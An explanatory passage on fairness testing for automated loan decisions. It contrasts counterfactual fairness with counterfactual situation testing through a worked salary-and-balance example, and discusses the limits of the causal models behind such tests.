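Here Ŷ(a′) is the decision the same person would have received if the attribute had been a′ and everything that depends on it had changed too. Both sides of the equation start from the person's actual record. Counterfactual fairness therefore compares each person with an adjusted version of the same person, whereas demographic parity compares groups.

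### One loan applicant, two answers

Suppose the bank adds salary and balance together and lends to anyone whose total reaches a threshold.

| Applicant | Salary | Balance | Total | Threshold of 50,000 | Threshold of 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 35,000 | 7,048 | 42,048 | Rejected | Rejected |
| A man with the same finances | 35,000 | 7,048 | 42,048 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Her adjusted counterpart | 50,796 | 13,852 | 64,648 | Approved | Rejected |

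With a threshold of 50,000, the switching test finds nothing wrong, because the bank applied one rule to everyone and would also have rejected a man with her finances. The adjusted comparison finds that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. This shows that the rule passes on a disadvantage that began elsewhere, perhaps with employers who pay women less.

Neither answer settles what the bank should do. She has to repay the loan from a salary of 35,000, and lending to her as if she earned 50,796 could leave her with a debt she can't afford. That risk bears on whether the bank's treatment of her is justified under EU law on indirect discrimination, the area for which Alvarez and Ruggieri designed their method.

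One pair of decisions may be a fluke, so counterfactual situation testing extends an older method called situation testing. For each complainant, the older method finds equal numbers of women and men with records like hers, then compares how the model treated the two groups. Counterfactual situation testing selects the women in the same way but picks men whose records resemble the adjusted counterpart's. Because each group has several people, the tester can put a confidence interval around the difference.

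Counterfactual situation testing can give a different result from counterfactual fairness, as the column for a threshold of 65,000 shows. The woman and her counterpart are both rejected, so the model is counterfactually fair to her. But her counterpart misses the threshold by only 352. Many of the men most like him will be just above it and get loans, while women with totals near 42,000 get none, so the test would flag her case.

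Alvarez and Ruggieri tried the method on this kind of loan decision and in a second case study. They found more cases of possible discrimination with it than with ordinary situation testing at each group size they tried, and they found some even when the model was counterfactually fair.

Finding more cases supports the method less than it may seem to, because the count reflects the causal model's assumptions about society as well as the bank's decisions. In the causal model, being a woman lowers salary, so every woman's male counterpart is richer than she is. A bank that prefers richer applicants will approve more of the men who resemble those counterparts, so the method will find more cases almost automatically.

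Alvarez and Ruggieri present the method as a way of putting Kohler-Hausmann's criticism into practice. It answers part of that criticism because it no longer assumes that salary and balance are neutral. But the graph still treats sex and salary as separate variables joined by an arrow. Mossé and colleagues report that critics reject such graphs when one variable is partly made up of the other. If lower economic status is part of what it means to be a woman in a given society, as one philosophical account they discuss allows, the arrow connects sex to something that is already part of it.

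### What the records can't confirm

The adjusted counterpart is only as accurate as the causal model used to produce it. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables, and warn that this is hard to test. In a study of race, region could be such a factor. If Black applicants are more likely to live in a region where everyone earns less, a model that leaves out region will overestimate their counterparts' earnings.

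Measuring every such factor would still not be enough. At a hypothetical bank, half the women earn 30,000 and half earn 40,000, while half the men earn 40,000 and half earn 60,000. In one causal model, the same traits raise pay for both sexes. In another, some trait, such as hard bargaining, raises pay for men and lowers it for women.

| Woman's salary | Male counterpart if the trait helps both sexes | Male counterpart if the trait helps men and hurts women |
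|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 40,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

Both models predict the same salaries for the bank's customers. If the bank lends to people who earn at least 50,000, then under the first model the male counterpart of the woman who earns 30,000 would also be rejected, so she has no complaint. Under the second, he would get the loan. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which model is right, because no record shows what the same person would earn as a man and as a woman. Evidence about bargaining might help, but it would have to come from outside the bank's data.

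Alvarez and Ruggieri want experts and other people with a stake in the outcome to agree on a causal model before anyone runs the test. Agreement may be difficult in a lawsuit, because the bank would favour a model that produces poorer counterparts and the complainant would favour one that produces richer counterparts. A tester can at least repeat the comparison with every model that either side can defend, and report which complaints are supported under all of them.
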